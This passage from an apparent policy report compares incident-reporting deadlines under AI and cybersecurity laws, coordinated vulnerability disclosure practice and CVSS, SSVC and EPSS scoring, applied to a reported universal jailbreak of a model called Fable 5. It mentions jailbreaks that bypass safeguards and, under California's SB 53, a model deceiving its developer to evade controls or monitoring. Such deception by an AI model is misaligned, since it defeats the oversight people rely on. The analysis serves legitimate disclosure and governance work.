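| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
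| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

The deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonably likely causal link is enough. The initial report describes the harm, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and the developer's response so far. Until the incident is resolved, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of its resolution. A developer that has not signed the Code still has to report without undue delay, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to do so.

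California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
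- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under the law, a catastrophic risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If a hacker gets ransomware code from a jailbroken model and runs the attack personally, the attack may therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage it does.

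The developer must normally send the report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. The report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model (Goodwin, 2025). The developer may amend the report later. Goodwin describes the 24-hour report as going to the same office, but Mayer Brown (2025) explains that it goes to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, the Office of Emergency Services and the state's attorney general may also pass reports to the federal government. A developer's report to California could therefore reach officials who have the power to restrict the model.

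New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it sets no deadline yet. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the law in December 2025, she described the reporting deadline as 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred. The bill the legislature passed six months earlier also covered a "critical failure" of technical controls that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A severe jailbreak might have met that test before anyone was hurt. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the law close to California's.

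### The rules for infrastructure

NIS2 covers organisations such as electricity suppliers, hospitals and cloud providers. They must report incidents that cause, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to themselves or considerable damage to others. In the early warning, they state whether they suspect a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected. In the 72-hour notification, they add an initial assessment of severity and impact, which the CRA requires much later for an exploited vulnerability. The final report is due a month after that notification. National versions of NIS2 differ on when the clock starts and who receives the report.

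DORA requires a financial firm to judge an incident's severity before it sends anything, because it must report only major incidents. EU rules set the criteria, including the number of clients affected, the length of the outage and the loss of data. The initial notification should contain only the most significant information because staff are busy handling the incident at that point, according to the technical standard in the Council of the EU's register. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours of the initial notification, and a final report about a month later.

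A bank can classify an incident within hours because it can count failed payments and locked-out customers. An AI developer assessing a jailbreak must estimate what strangers might do with the model's answers, and no law yet gives developers thresholds comparable to those for banks.

India's six-hour rule covers a broad list of incidents, including attacks and suspicious activity affecting AI systems. An organisation can report what it knows within six hours and add details later, so the first report is fast but less detailed, like the CRA's early warning.

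### What if nobody has used the jailbreak?

A vulnerability is a weakness, an exploited vulnerability is one that someone has used maliciously, and an incident is the resulting harm or disruption. Under most of these laws, exploitation or an incident starts the clock. SCHUTZWERK reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, told manufacturers in September 2026 that publishing an exploit does not by itself make a vulnerability "actively exploited". The CRA's recitals also exempt vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing. On the published facts, Amazon's findings about Fable 5 would therefore not have required a CRA notification, even if the reporting duties had already applied.

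The AI laws also generally set no deadline for reporting an unused jailbreak. It has not killed anyone, damaged property or disrupted infrastructure, so it isn't a serious incident under the AI Act. California's rule on deceptive models requires no harm, but it covers models that deceive their developers, not users who get around a model's safeguards. California's 24-hour deadline applies only if a critical safety incident has occurred. India's broad wording leaves some doubt, because a developer might class a researcher's repeated jailbreak attempts as suspicious activity.

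An unused jailbreak could trigger a slower duty under the EU Code of Practice. Signatories must update a model's safety report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. A universal jailbreak could undermine a case that relied on the safeguards it defeats. The update has no deadline in hours, and the developer decides whether such grounds exist.

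There is a good argument for leaving vulnerabilities that no one has exploited out of mandatory reporting. Security researchers find them constantly, and a central store of unfixed flaws would attract spies and criminals. But the argument is weaker for a jailbreak that gives substantial help with a biological weapon, because the first evidence of misuse could be an attack.

AI developers can look for misuse more easily than most software makers. A company whose program runs on customers' machines may never see an attack, but the developer of a hosted model can search recent conversations for the reported technique. It might find within hours that someone else has used it. But the developer can't tell from the logs whether that person then carried out an attack, so it may not know whether a reportable incident followed.

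### A duty to notify and an order to act

A company can meet every reporting deadline and keep its product online. Withdrawal is a separate decision, and European authorities must usually carry out an evaluation before ordering it. Under the CRA, a national authority with reason to suspect a significant cybersecurity risk evaluates the product and can then demand a correction or withdrawal. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a model's risks if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concerns. It can also restrict or recall a model.

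Under US export controls, the Commerce Department can require a licence by sending a company a letter, as it did with Fable 5. The rules do not say who must test a reported jailbreak, what evidence is enough or how long the company has to answer. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies in court. The penalties are heavier than those for late reporting, and wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

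This power lets a government act before a dangerous capability spreads abroad, when a month of evaluation might be too long. But an export-control letter can arrive at any time and take effect immediately, whereas a reporting law specifies which event starts the clock, how long the company has and what it must send.

### A report on a Friday at 6 pm

Suppose a researcher sends a developer a credible report of a universal jailbreak at 6 pm on a Friday. The developer offers its model in Europe, the United States and India, through a browser and its own phone app. The report contains working prompts but no evidence of misuse.

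The developer probably doesn't have to report to anyone by Saturday evening, by Monday evening, or two weeks later. It should still start an initial assessment on Friday night, because what it finds may start a reporting deadline.

Now suppose that the researcher also sends evidence that criminals used the technique to break into a European bank and an electricity supplier. By 8 pm the developer has found the matching account in its logs, both victims have confirmed the break-ins, and the bank has classified its incident as major. The deadlines would then be as follows:

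| Rule and who reports | By Saturday evening | By Monday evening | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA: the developer, if the Act covers the jailbreak | Early warning, by 8 pm | Fuller notification, by 8 pm | Final report only if a fix was ready on the first evening; otherwise 14 days after the fix |
| AI Act and Code: the developer | Nothing | Nothing, unless the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted the power supply; that report was due on Sunday | Initial report on the cybersecurity breach, due the previous week |
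| SB 53: the developer | Nothing, unless a critical safety incident puts life in imminent danger | Nothing more | Nothing yet; a report on a critical safety incident is due the next day |
| RAISE Act, from 2027: the developer | Nothing | Report, if this is a critical safety incident | Nothing new |
| NIS2: the electricity supplier | Early warning | Fuller notification | Nothing; the final report is due a month after the notification |
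| DORA: the bank | Initial notification, due by midnight on Friday | Intermediate report, by midnight if the bank filed at its first deadline | Nothing; the final report comes later |
| India: the developer, if the directions cover the event | Report, due by midnight on Friday | Nothing fixed | Nothing fixed |

If the criminals also took personal data from the bank, the bank has until Monday evening to notify the data protection authority. Under EU law, deadlines set in hours run through the weekend. DORA lets some smaller financial firms wait until noon on the next working day, but banks don't get that extension for their first two reports.

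The victims have some of the earliest deadlines, but the developer may be the only one that knows how the attackers got help from the model. None of these laws requires the developer to phone the bank on Friday night. If the developer waits, the bank may not learn of the break-in until later, and its own clock will not start until then.

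## How coordinated disclosure works in software and infrastructure

Reporting laws specify when a company must notify an authority, but not how to check a report, fix the flaw or warn the product's users. Software companies handle these steps through coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker first and the public later, on an agreed schedule. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) is a widely used handbook from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated disclosures since 1988. It describes a process in which people who know of a flaw keep deciding what to do about it and whom to inform, until nothing remains to be done and everyone who needs to know has been told.

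Two international standards cover the company's side of coordinated disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers disclosure itself, which includes receiving reports of flaws and publishing advice about them. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the steps in between, investigating the reports and fixing the flaws. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts the second standard into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. Deployment comes last because a published fix protects users only after it is installed.

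### The people involved

The finder discovers the flaw, and the reporter tells others about it. They are often the same person, but in the case of the Fable 5 bypass, Amazon's researchers found it and the company's chief executive mentioned it to the White House. The vendor makes the product and is usually the only one who can fix it. Deployers, such as banks and hospitals, run the product and install the fix.

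A coordinator such as CERT/CC helps when the finder can't reach the vendor, when the two disagree, or when many vendors have the same flaw. CERT/CC declines some reports, including valid ones, when the flaw is minor or its staff are short of time. Anyone who submits a report accepts that CERT/CC will decide how to coordinate the case and what to publish on its own site. The reporter can still publish independently at any time.

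The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a separate body from CAISI, coordinates disclosures and orders federal agencies to fix dangerous flaws. Some finders hesitate to tell a government about a flaw because intelligence agencies collect unfixed flaws for their own use. The United States has an interagency procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose or withhold such a flaw. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* exempts the reports it collects from that procedure, so other agencies can't vote to keep them secret.

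### From receipt to publication

In July 2026 CISA, the NSA and their counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published a joint guide for vendors, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). Combined with CERT/CC's procedure, it gives the following sequence:

1. **Receipt.** The vendor publishes a policy that explains what researchers may test and where to send reports. The reports should not go through ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or reveal them by accident.
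2. **Acknowledgement.** The vendor replies within a set time, such as two to three business days.
3. **Validation.** An analyst checks that the flaw exists, usually by reproducing it.
4. **Severity rating.** The vendor judges the danger, with the help of a system such as SSVC or CVSS, and decides what to fix first. It should not assume that customers have set up other protections.
5. **Notice to other vendors.** If other companies build the faulty component into their own products, the vendor or a coordinator warns them privately and, where possible, gives them the patch before publication.
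6. **Fix.** Engineers write and test a patch, look for similar flaws elsewhere in the product, and let the finder check the result.
7. **Advisory.** The vendor drafts a notice that describes the flaw, the affected versions, the severity, the remedy and any known attacks. The flaw also gets a number in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). CERT/CC typically shares its own draft with the vendor and the reporter one to two weeks before publication.
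8. **Publication.** Vendor, reporter and coordinator aim to publish at the same time. If the vendor disputes the assessment, CERT/CC publishes the vendor's statement too.

The joint guide suggests a time only for acknowledging a report, which is two to three working days. A report sent at 6 pm on a Friday could therefore wait until Wednesday for a reply. Under the guide, vendors set their own periods for repair and publication, and it recommends that they evaluate their response times. It has no data on how long vendors actually take, so the suggested time describes good practice rather than typical performance.

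### Deciding whether to believe a report

An analyst first checks scope, meaning whether the company would be responsible for dealing with the report if it were true. If not, the analyst can pass it to someone better placed to handle it, without judging whether it is true. However, CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* advises vendors to handle an out-of-scope report like any other if it describes a flaw they can fix. AI companies that exclude jailbreaks from their programmes could follow the same advice.

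The next question is credibility. CERT/CC's *Report Validation* tells analysts to presume that a report is credible and then look for reasons to reject it, because a little wasted work is better than dismissing a real flaw. An analyst may treat a report as credible once the vendor confirms the flaw, or once somebody who is neither the vendor nor the reporter does. Until then the analyst has to weigh the signs:

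| In favour | Against |
|---|---|
| Enough detail to reproduce the flaw | Vagueness about the product, version or conditions |
| Working demonstration code | Raw output from a testing tool |
| A clear attack scenario | No explanation of what the attacker gains |
| A sober account of the impact | Extraordinary claims with ordinary evidence |
| Screenshots that support a written description | A link to a video in place of a description |

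CERT/CC doesn't combine these signs into a score because they have no common unit. It also leaves bad grammar off the list because many reporters write in a foreign language.

Asking what an attacker gains from a flaw is similar to asking how much capability an attacker gains from an AI model, which AI assessors try to measure. Someone with full control of a computer can already do a great deal of damage, so anyone reporting a flaw that requires such control has to explain what more the flaw would let an attacker do.

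CERT/CC also separates the question of whether a flaw exists from claims about its impact. A report can be wrong about the damage even when the flaw is real, although an exaggerated impact is a reason for more suspicion. This distinction would have been useful in June 2026, when officials who had Amazon's written report could have provisionally accepted that Fable 5 behaved as the researchers described while treating the danger as an open question.

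When the recipient of a report lacks the time or equipment to reproduce a flaw, the analyst can weigh the reporter's reputation against the claims and the harm that would follow if they were true. This is the closest software practice comes to acting on a third party's word. A good reputation can keep a thin report from being rejected, but CERT/CC doesn't count it as confirmation. In CERT/CC's experience, reporters with good reputations have usually earned them by sending good reports, so the analyst should rarely have to rely on reputation alone.

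### How long a flaw stays secret

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a default embargo of 45 days, whether or not a patch is ready. CERT/CC considers that "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. It allows more time when a fix requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. CISA negotiates its schedules, but may publish after 45 days if a vendor doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable timetable. The *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, sets a limit of 90 days, or less if the software's maintainer releases a fix sooner.

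CERT/CC defends publishing flaws that nobody has fixed because finders who see no dependable route to publication often post their findings themselves to force the vendor to act. Secrecy also protects people less as time passes, because someone else may find the same flaw. If a second report arrives during an embargo, CERT/CC advises the vendor to consider speeding up disclosure, after checking that the report is independent and not the original one arriving by another route. US officials faced the same problem of judging independence when at least five other companies called about Fable 5 after Amazon did.

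Embargoes become harder to keep as more people learn about the vulnerability. CERT/CC therefore recommends shorter ones for cases that involve many vendors, even though those vendors may need more time to coordinate. A vendor that is making progress can ask for an extension, but the finder can refuse, because the embargo is a courtesy. A vendor that has ignored repeated messages for two weeks counts as unresponsive once the agreed date has passed. If there was no agreed date, it counts as unresponsive six weeks after its last reply.

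### When attackers already have the flaw

Evidence of an attack effectively ends the embargo. CERT/CC then tells everyone involved to publish whatever advice they have, even if the vendor can only confirm that it is working on the problem. Customers can use a workaround, such as switching off the faulty feature or disconnecting a system from the internet, until a patch arrives.

CISA keeps a public list of flaws that attackers have used, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. As SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* recounts, CISA started the list in 2021 and ordered federal agencies to patch the listed flaws within set periods. On 10 June 2026, two days before the Fable 5 order, CISA (2026) replaced a single emphasis on exploitation with a wider test. Agencies now answer four questions:

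- Can people reach the affected system from outside the agency?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the system?

The answers lead to deadlines of 3 to 60 days, though some low-risk flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade. The deadline can change if the facts change. For example, an agency that takes a system off the internet may get more time to patch it. In the most urgent cases, the agency must also check whether an attacker has already broken in.

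CISA's accompanying guidance divides the first three days into hours. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out the recommended steps:

| Time after CISA lists the flaw | What the agency should do |
|---|---|
| Within 2 hours | Decide whether the urgent deadline applies, call in the response team, and set up communications that an intruder can't read |
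| 2 to 24 hours | Save evidence that would vanish when a machine is switched off, then install critical patches |
| 6 to 24 hours | Begin to isolate affected systems without destroying evidence or alerting the intruder |
| 24 to 48 hours | Begin to search the evidence for signs of a break-in |
| 48 to 72 hours | Write a report with a timeline, findings and next steps |

This speed depends on work that other people have already done. CISA has established that attackers are using the flaw, so each affected agency only has to decide what that means for its own systems. The three-day deadline also assumes that a patch or other mitigation exists, as *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* points out, so the agency doesn't have to develop one.

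A patch may come too late to keep attackers out. In June 2026, CISA gave agencies three days to deal with CVE-2026-10520, a flaw in a product called Sentry. SC Media reports that the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for security problems, found 19 vulnerable Sentry systems, two of which already contained backdoors. Patching those two systems would close the flaw but wouldn't necessarily remove the intruder.

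### Log4Shell, November and December 2021

Log4j is a free component that a great many Java programs use to record events. The flaw known as Log4Shell let an attacker run code on a server by getting it to record a specially written piece of text. The disclosure began in the usual way and turned into an emergency within about two weeks:

- **Wednesday 24 November 2021.** Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud's security team privately reports the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains Log4j. The flaw has been there since 2013.
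- **Thursday 9 December.** Apache patches the flaw, but attackers are already using it.
- **Friday 10 December.** The flaw's official CVE number becomes available. Its CVSS score is 10, the maximum.
- **Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 December.** Companies patch through the weekend.
- **Monday 13 December.** Apache releases a second fix because the first was incomplete.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, investigated the case in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). Someone told the board that "no one in the industry was sleeping that weekend" because people were trying to patch millions of servers (quoted in Lanterman, 2022).

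Apache had 15 days between the private report of the Log4j vulnerability and its first patch, while everyone else had only hours to respond. They could judge the severity quickly because the attack was easy, gave control of the server and worked on very common software. Finding every copy of Log4j took much longer because companies often didn't know which of their products contained it.

CBS News reports that Robert Silvers, who chaired the board, praised the Alibaba researcher for reporting the flaw to Apache first. That gave the maintainers a head start, but the flaw still became public before customers had the patch.

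The board was not aware of any significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB report not aware of any significant Log4j-based attacks*. But the board found that many organisations didn't collect information on Log4j attacks and reporting was largely voluntary, so the lack of known attacks may partly reflect poor records. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer, so the emergency weekend dealt with only part of the problem.

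### Equipment that cannot stop

A company that runs its software on its own servers can often give most customers a fix quickly. A power station or waterworks may have to wait for planned maintenance, because restarting the computers that control turbines or pumps can interrupt the supply. Smaller embedded devices can be even harder to fix, because some need new firmware or physical replacement, which CERT/CC expects to happen slowly, if at all.

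Publishing a flaw is more dangerous when it is in infrastructure, because attackers learn where to look on the day the advisory appears, while operators may need weeks to act on it. CISA, whose programme covers industrial control systems and medical devices, may arrange for users to obtain, test and apply a fix before the public hears of the flaw. It considers the vendor's estimate of how long customers will need when it sets the disclosure date. CERT/CC also gives early warning to critical infrastructure sites that it believes are at risk.

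Each additional operator who receives an early warning might leak it, so a coordinator has to weigh protecting the supply against keeping the vulnerability secret. Workarounds make this choice easier. For example, an operator who can disconnect a vulnerable controller from outside networks may be able to wait safely for the next maintenance period.

A hasty patch can cause the kind of disruption it is meant to prevent. In November 2026, Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, several banks and the NSA's classified network had outages. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the NSA outage to patching. Clayton attributed the week's outages more generally to "maintenance and technical changes", so some may have had other causes. Yuval Itzchakov, the technology chief of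 a security company, said that emergency patches now enter core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing.

The flaws behind the NSA outage were reportedly in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. AI-assisted researchers had found bugs in every version released in the past decade. Operators therefore had good reason to patch quickly, but doing so was also risky. Deciding how fast to patch means weighing the severity of the flaw against what happens if the repair fails.

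### More flaws than people can sort

AI has made flaws much easier to find. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new software vulnerabilities that year, more than double the total for 2025. According to Lichtenberg, VulnCheck's Josh Bressers believes AI is behind most of them. Microsoft fixed 1,474 flaws in its October updates and another 1,094 in November.

The increase has overwhelmed some software maintainers, *Policy Pulse* reported in July 2026. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who can't check reports as fast as a finder with an AI model can produce them. The counts above include only catalogued flaws, not the reports that maintainers read and rejected, so they understate the work of triage and don't show how often AI-written reports are wrong.

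AI also weakens some of the signs that analysts have relied on. A language model can write a specific, well-organised report with a plausible attack scenario about a flaw that doesn't exist. A demonstration that an analyst can run is harder to fake, so it has become more valuable. CERT/CC's presumption of credibility made sense when a bad report meant a little extra work, but a team that gives hundreds of reports the benefit of the doubt may now miss a real emergency.

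Public bodies have responded by concentrating on a few flaws and doing less for the rest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to add severity scores and other details to catalogued flaws in its national database. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Since 15 April, NIST has given priority to flaws in the KEV catalogue, in software the federal government uses and in other critical software, according to *Policy Pulse*. It aims to process KEV flaws within one business day.

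NIST no longer routinely gives a separate severity score to flaws that aren't on the priority list, and it marked about 29,000 older flaws in its backlog as "Not Scheduled". A company has to assess those flaws itself or rely on the vendor's rating, and some may still be serious. NIST's choice is sensible if attackers mostly use flaws that are already on the priority list, but it won't help with the first attack on any other flaw.

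### What carries over to AI models

Of the disclosure practices used in software and infrastructure, the methods for checking a report transfer best to AI. An AI developer can acknowledge a jailbreak report, presume it is credible, assess whether the bypass works separately from its impact, and ask what an attacker gains. Existing methods are enough for this, though the analyst has to repeat a jailbreak many times because its results vary.

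Fixes are easier to distribute for a hosted model than for Log4j. The developer can update a classifier for every customer at once, without waiting for millions of server owners to install a patch. Open-weight models, which people download and run themselves, are more like devices that never receive updates, because the developer can't recall or repair the copies. Even for a hosted model, a quick fix can cause problems, as the new Fable 5 classifier did for ordinary debugging.

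Public advisories are a poor fit for jailbreaks because the people endangered have no patch to install, and the details would mainly help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but be allowed to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. The developer would still face a deadline, which distinguishes an embargo from a simple promise of secrecy.

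It is also harder to tell who else needs a warning. A software vendor can search its products for Log4j, but checking for a jailbreak means trying the technique on each developer's model, possibly in several variations. *Policy Pulse* adds that a universal jailbreak can affect every company that builds on the model, and that existing disclosure programmes weren't designed for this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC, to notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time under a limited embargo.

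CISA's urgent deadlines bind federal agencies that use a product, and other customers decide for themselves whether to follow them. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order instead went to the maker of the model, and every customer lost access. Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5, while CERT/CC normally gives a vendor 45 days before it publishes a flaw. CERT/CC would move much faster if it had evidence of an attack. By that standard, the most urgent thing to check in June was whether a China-linked group had already used Amazon's technique, which was suspected but unconfirmed.

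## How software severity is scored, and how far scorers agree

Many software companies rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns eight judgments about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. Anthropic modelled its proposed jailbreak scale on CVSS, so the strengths and weaknesses of CVSS matter for AI too. Two trained people often give the same flaw different scores, and one person may score it differently a few months later.

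### The eight judgments in a CVSS score

FIRST, a US-based nonprofit, owns and manages the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Version 3.1 has three scores. The Base Score describes the flaw itself and, according to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, assumes the reasonable worst case across the environments where people run the product. The optional Temporal Score adjusts the Base Score for facts that change over time, such as whether a patch exists, and the optional Environmental Score adjusts it for one organisation's systems.

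To get a Base Score, the scorer picks one answer for each of eight metrics. Seven of the answers have a fixed numerical weight, and the eighth, Scope, determines which version of the formula applies. The table shows the answers for Log4Shell, the December 2021 flaw in the Log4j logging component, from the official vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2021-44228* (2021).

| Metric | What the scorer decides | Possible answers | Log4Shell | Weight |
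|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker must be | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack Complexity | Whether the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low, High | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, Low, High | None | 0.85 |
| User Interaction | Whether another person must do something | None, Required | None | 0.85 |
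| Scope | Whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component's security boundary | Unchanged, Changed | Changed | – |
| Confidentiality | How much information the attacker can read | None, Low, High | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | None, Low, High | High | 0.56 |
| Availability | How far the attacker can disrupt the component | None, Low, High | High | 0.56 |

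### Log4Shell, from answers to 10.0

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out the formula. With the weights above, the calculation has five steps:

1. **Exploitability.** Multiply the first four weights by a constant: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887.
2. **Combined impact.** Merge the three kinds of damage: 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.9148.
3. **Impact subscore.** Because Scope is Changed, use 7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.048.
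4. **Total.** Add the two subscores and multiply by 1.08, again because Scope is Changed: (3.887 + 6.048) × 1.08 = 10.73.
5. **Cap and round.** Cut anything above 10 down to 10, then round up to one decimal place: 10.0.

Scores from 9.0 to 10.0 count as critical, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium and 0.1 to 3.9 as low.

If a scorer had chosen Unchanged for Scope, the impact subscore would be 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873, and the total would round up to 9.8. Log4Shell is therefore critical either way. For flaws in the middle of the scale, changing a single answer is more likely to change the severity rating.

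### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released version 4.0 in 2023. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists the main changes:

- **Scope is gone.** Scorers instead rate the three kinds of damage twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems the attack reaches.
- **There is a new metric, Attack Requirements.** It covers conditions that must exist on the target before the attack can work.
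- **User Interaction has two degrees.** Passive interaction could be visiting a web page, while active interaction could be dismissing a security warning.
- **Each score has a label showing what went into it.** CVSS-B uses only the base metrics, for example, while CVSS-BTE also includes current threats and the organisation's own environment.

FIRST also replaced the formula. It sorted the possible combinations of answers into groups, asked experts to compare typical cases from each group, and derived the scores from their rankings.

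Version 4.0 also removed the "report confidence" metric, according to *CVSS V4.0* from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. In version 3.1, this metric let scorers lower the Temporal Score by at most 8%, for example from 10.0 to 9.2, if nobody had confirmed that the flaw existed. Removing it makes sense if the score is meant to describe only how bad a flaw would be. But anyone who passes on a version 4.0 score must then say separately whether the report is confirmed, or a minister could mistake an unconfirmed report scored 10 for an established fact.

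### SSVC: a decision in place of a number

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree. An analyst answers a few questions in turn, and each path through the tree ends in an action. Different users can have different trees. Nucleus Security's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* describes one common version, which ends in "Track", "Attend" or "Act".

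CISA used SSVC to design the patching deadlines it gave federal agencies in June 2026. The decision tree has four questions, about known exploitation, exposure, automation and control. The 16 possible sets of answers lead to five outcomes, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists in full.

In the official record for Log4Shell, CISA lists active exploitation, an attack that can be automated, and total control. CISA added Log4Shell to the KEV catalogue, its list of exploited flaws, on 10 December 2021, the day the record was published. An agency that found Log4Shell on a system today would have three days to fix it and would also have to check for a break-in.

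The next table also applies the tree to Log4Shell as it would have stood before any attacks, and to CVE-2021-44832, a later Log4j flaw. According to GCVE's *CVE-2021-44832*, CISA judged that the later flaw gives attackers total control, but nobody is exploiting it and attackers can't automate the attack.

| Flaw | Outsiders can reach the system | Outsiders cannot reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Log4Shell, after attacks began | 3 days, plus a check for a break-in | 3 days, plus a check for a break-in |
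| Log4Shell, before any attacks | 3 days | 60 days |
| CVE-2021-44832 | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

Log4Shell's Base Score is 10.0 in both of its rows because the flaw is the same. But the deadline for an internal system falls from 60 days to three once attacks begin. SSVC captures that change, and the agency doesn't need to work out what a 10.0 means for its schedule.

CISA's tree also has a rule for attacks that work only some of the time, as jailbreaks often do. Under CISA's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, an exploit counts as giving only partial control if its chance of giving total control is low, meaning that the attacker can't reasonably make enough attempts to succeed. The success rate therefore has to be judged together with the number of attempts the attacker can make.

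SSVC needs current data. CISA says it publishes its three answers for every catalogued flaw, leaving each agency to judge only whether its own system is exposed. But Resilient Cyber describes the data as still incomplete. Agencies must meet the deadlines in every case from about 7 December 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, so some may have to fill the gaps themselves.

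### EPSS: the chance of an attack

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will observe attackers using a flaw within the next 30 days. It is a machine-learning model that updates its estimates daily. The first version, begun in 2018, used 16 variables and could run in a spreadsheet, as one of its creators recounts in Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. The version from March 2022 used over 1,000 variables.

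Version 5 of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 published flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a test of how well the model ranks exploited flaws above harmless ones. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1.0. The previous version scored 0.514 and the new one 0.633 on the same data. These results come from the company that trains the model and sells support for it. They still show a large improvement over guessing, though considerable error remains.

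Log4Shell's estimate rose from 94.36% to 100.00% on the day version 5 came out, according to CVELogic's *CVE-2021-44228*. The timing suggests the new model, rather than new attacks, caused the rise. The estimate means somebody will almost certainly see an attack somewhere, but a bank can't tell from it whether its own servers are at risk.

The three systems therefore give three kinds of answer about the same flaw:

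| System | Question | Answer for Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How bad is the flaw? | 10.0, critical |
| SSVC, CISA's version | What should an agency do, and by when? | Fix it within 3 days and check for a break-in |
| EPSS | How likely is exploitation in the next 30 days? | 100.00% on 15 June 2026 |

EPSS covers only published flaws. It can't help a vendor on the day a private report arrives, when nobody else knows about the flaw.

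### How often do scorers agree?

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) ran one of the most detailed tests of scorer agreement in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*. They surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work and had an average of 6.5 years' experience with it. In winter 2020/21, they randomly assigned participants to two groups, each of which scored a different set of four vulnerabilities with CVSS version 3.1. They focused on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, three metrics that experts had told them often caused arguments.

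| Flaw and metric | How participants answered |
|---|---|
| Google Chrome flaw, Attack Vector | About 70% Network, 30% Local |
| Adobe Acrobat flaw, Attack Vector | About 60% Local, 40% Network |
| Interception of network traffic, Attack Vector | About 60% Network, nearly 30% Adjacent |
| Reflected cross-site scripting, User Interaction | 76% Required |
| Stored cross-site scripting, User Interaction | 58% Required |
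| Five different flaws, Scope | About 60% Unchanged, 40% Changed for each |

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. In the reflected kind, the victim has to click a prepared link, while in the stored kind the code is already on the page. Participants disagreed about whether just visiting a page counts as user interaction. Under FIRST's guidance it does, but many participants evidently didn't know that.

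They did even worse on Scope. The majority was wrong about both cross-site scripting flaws, for which the correct answer was Changed. One participant wrote that "if you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

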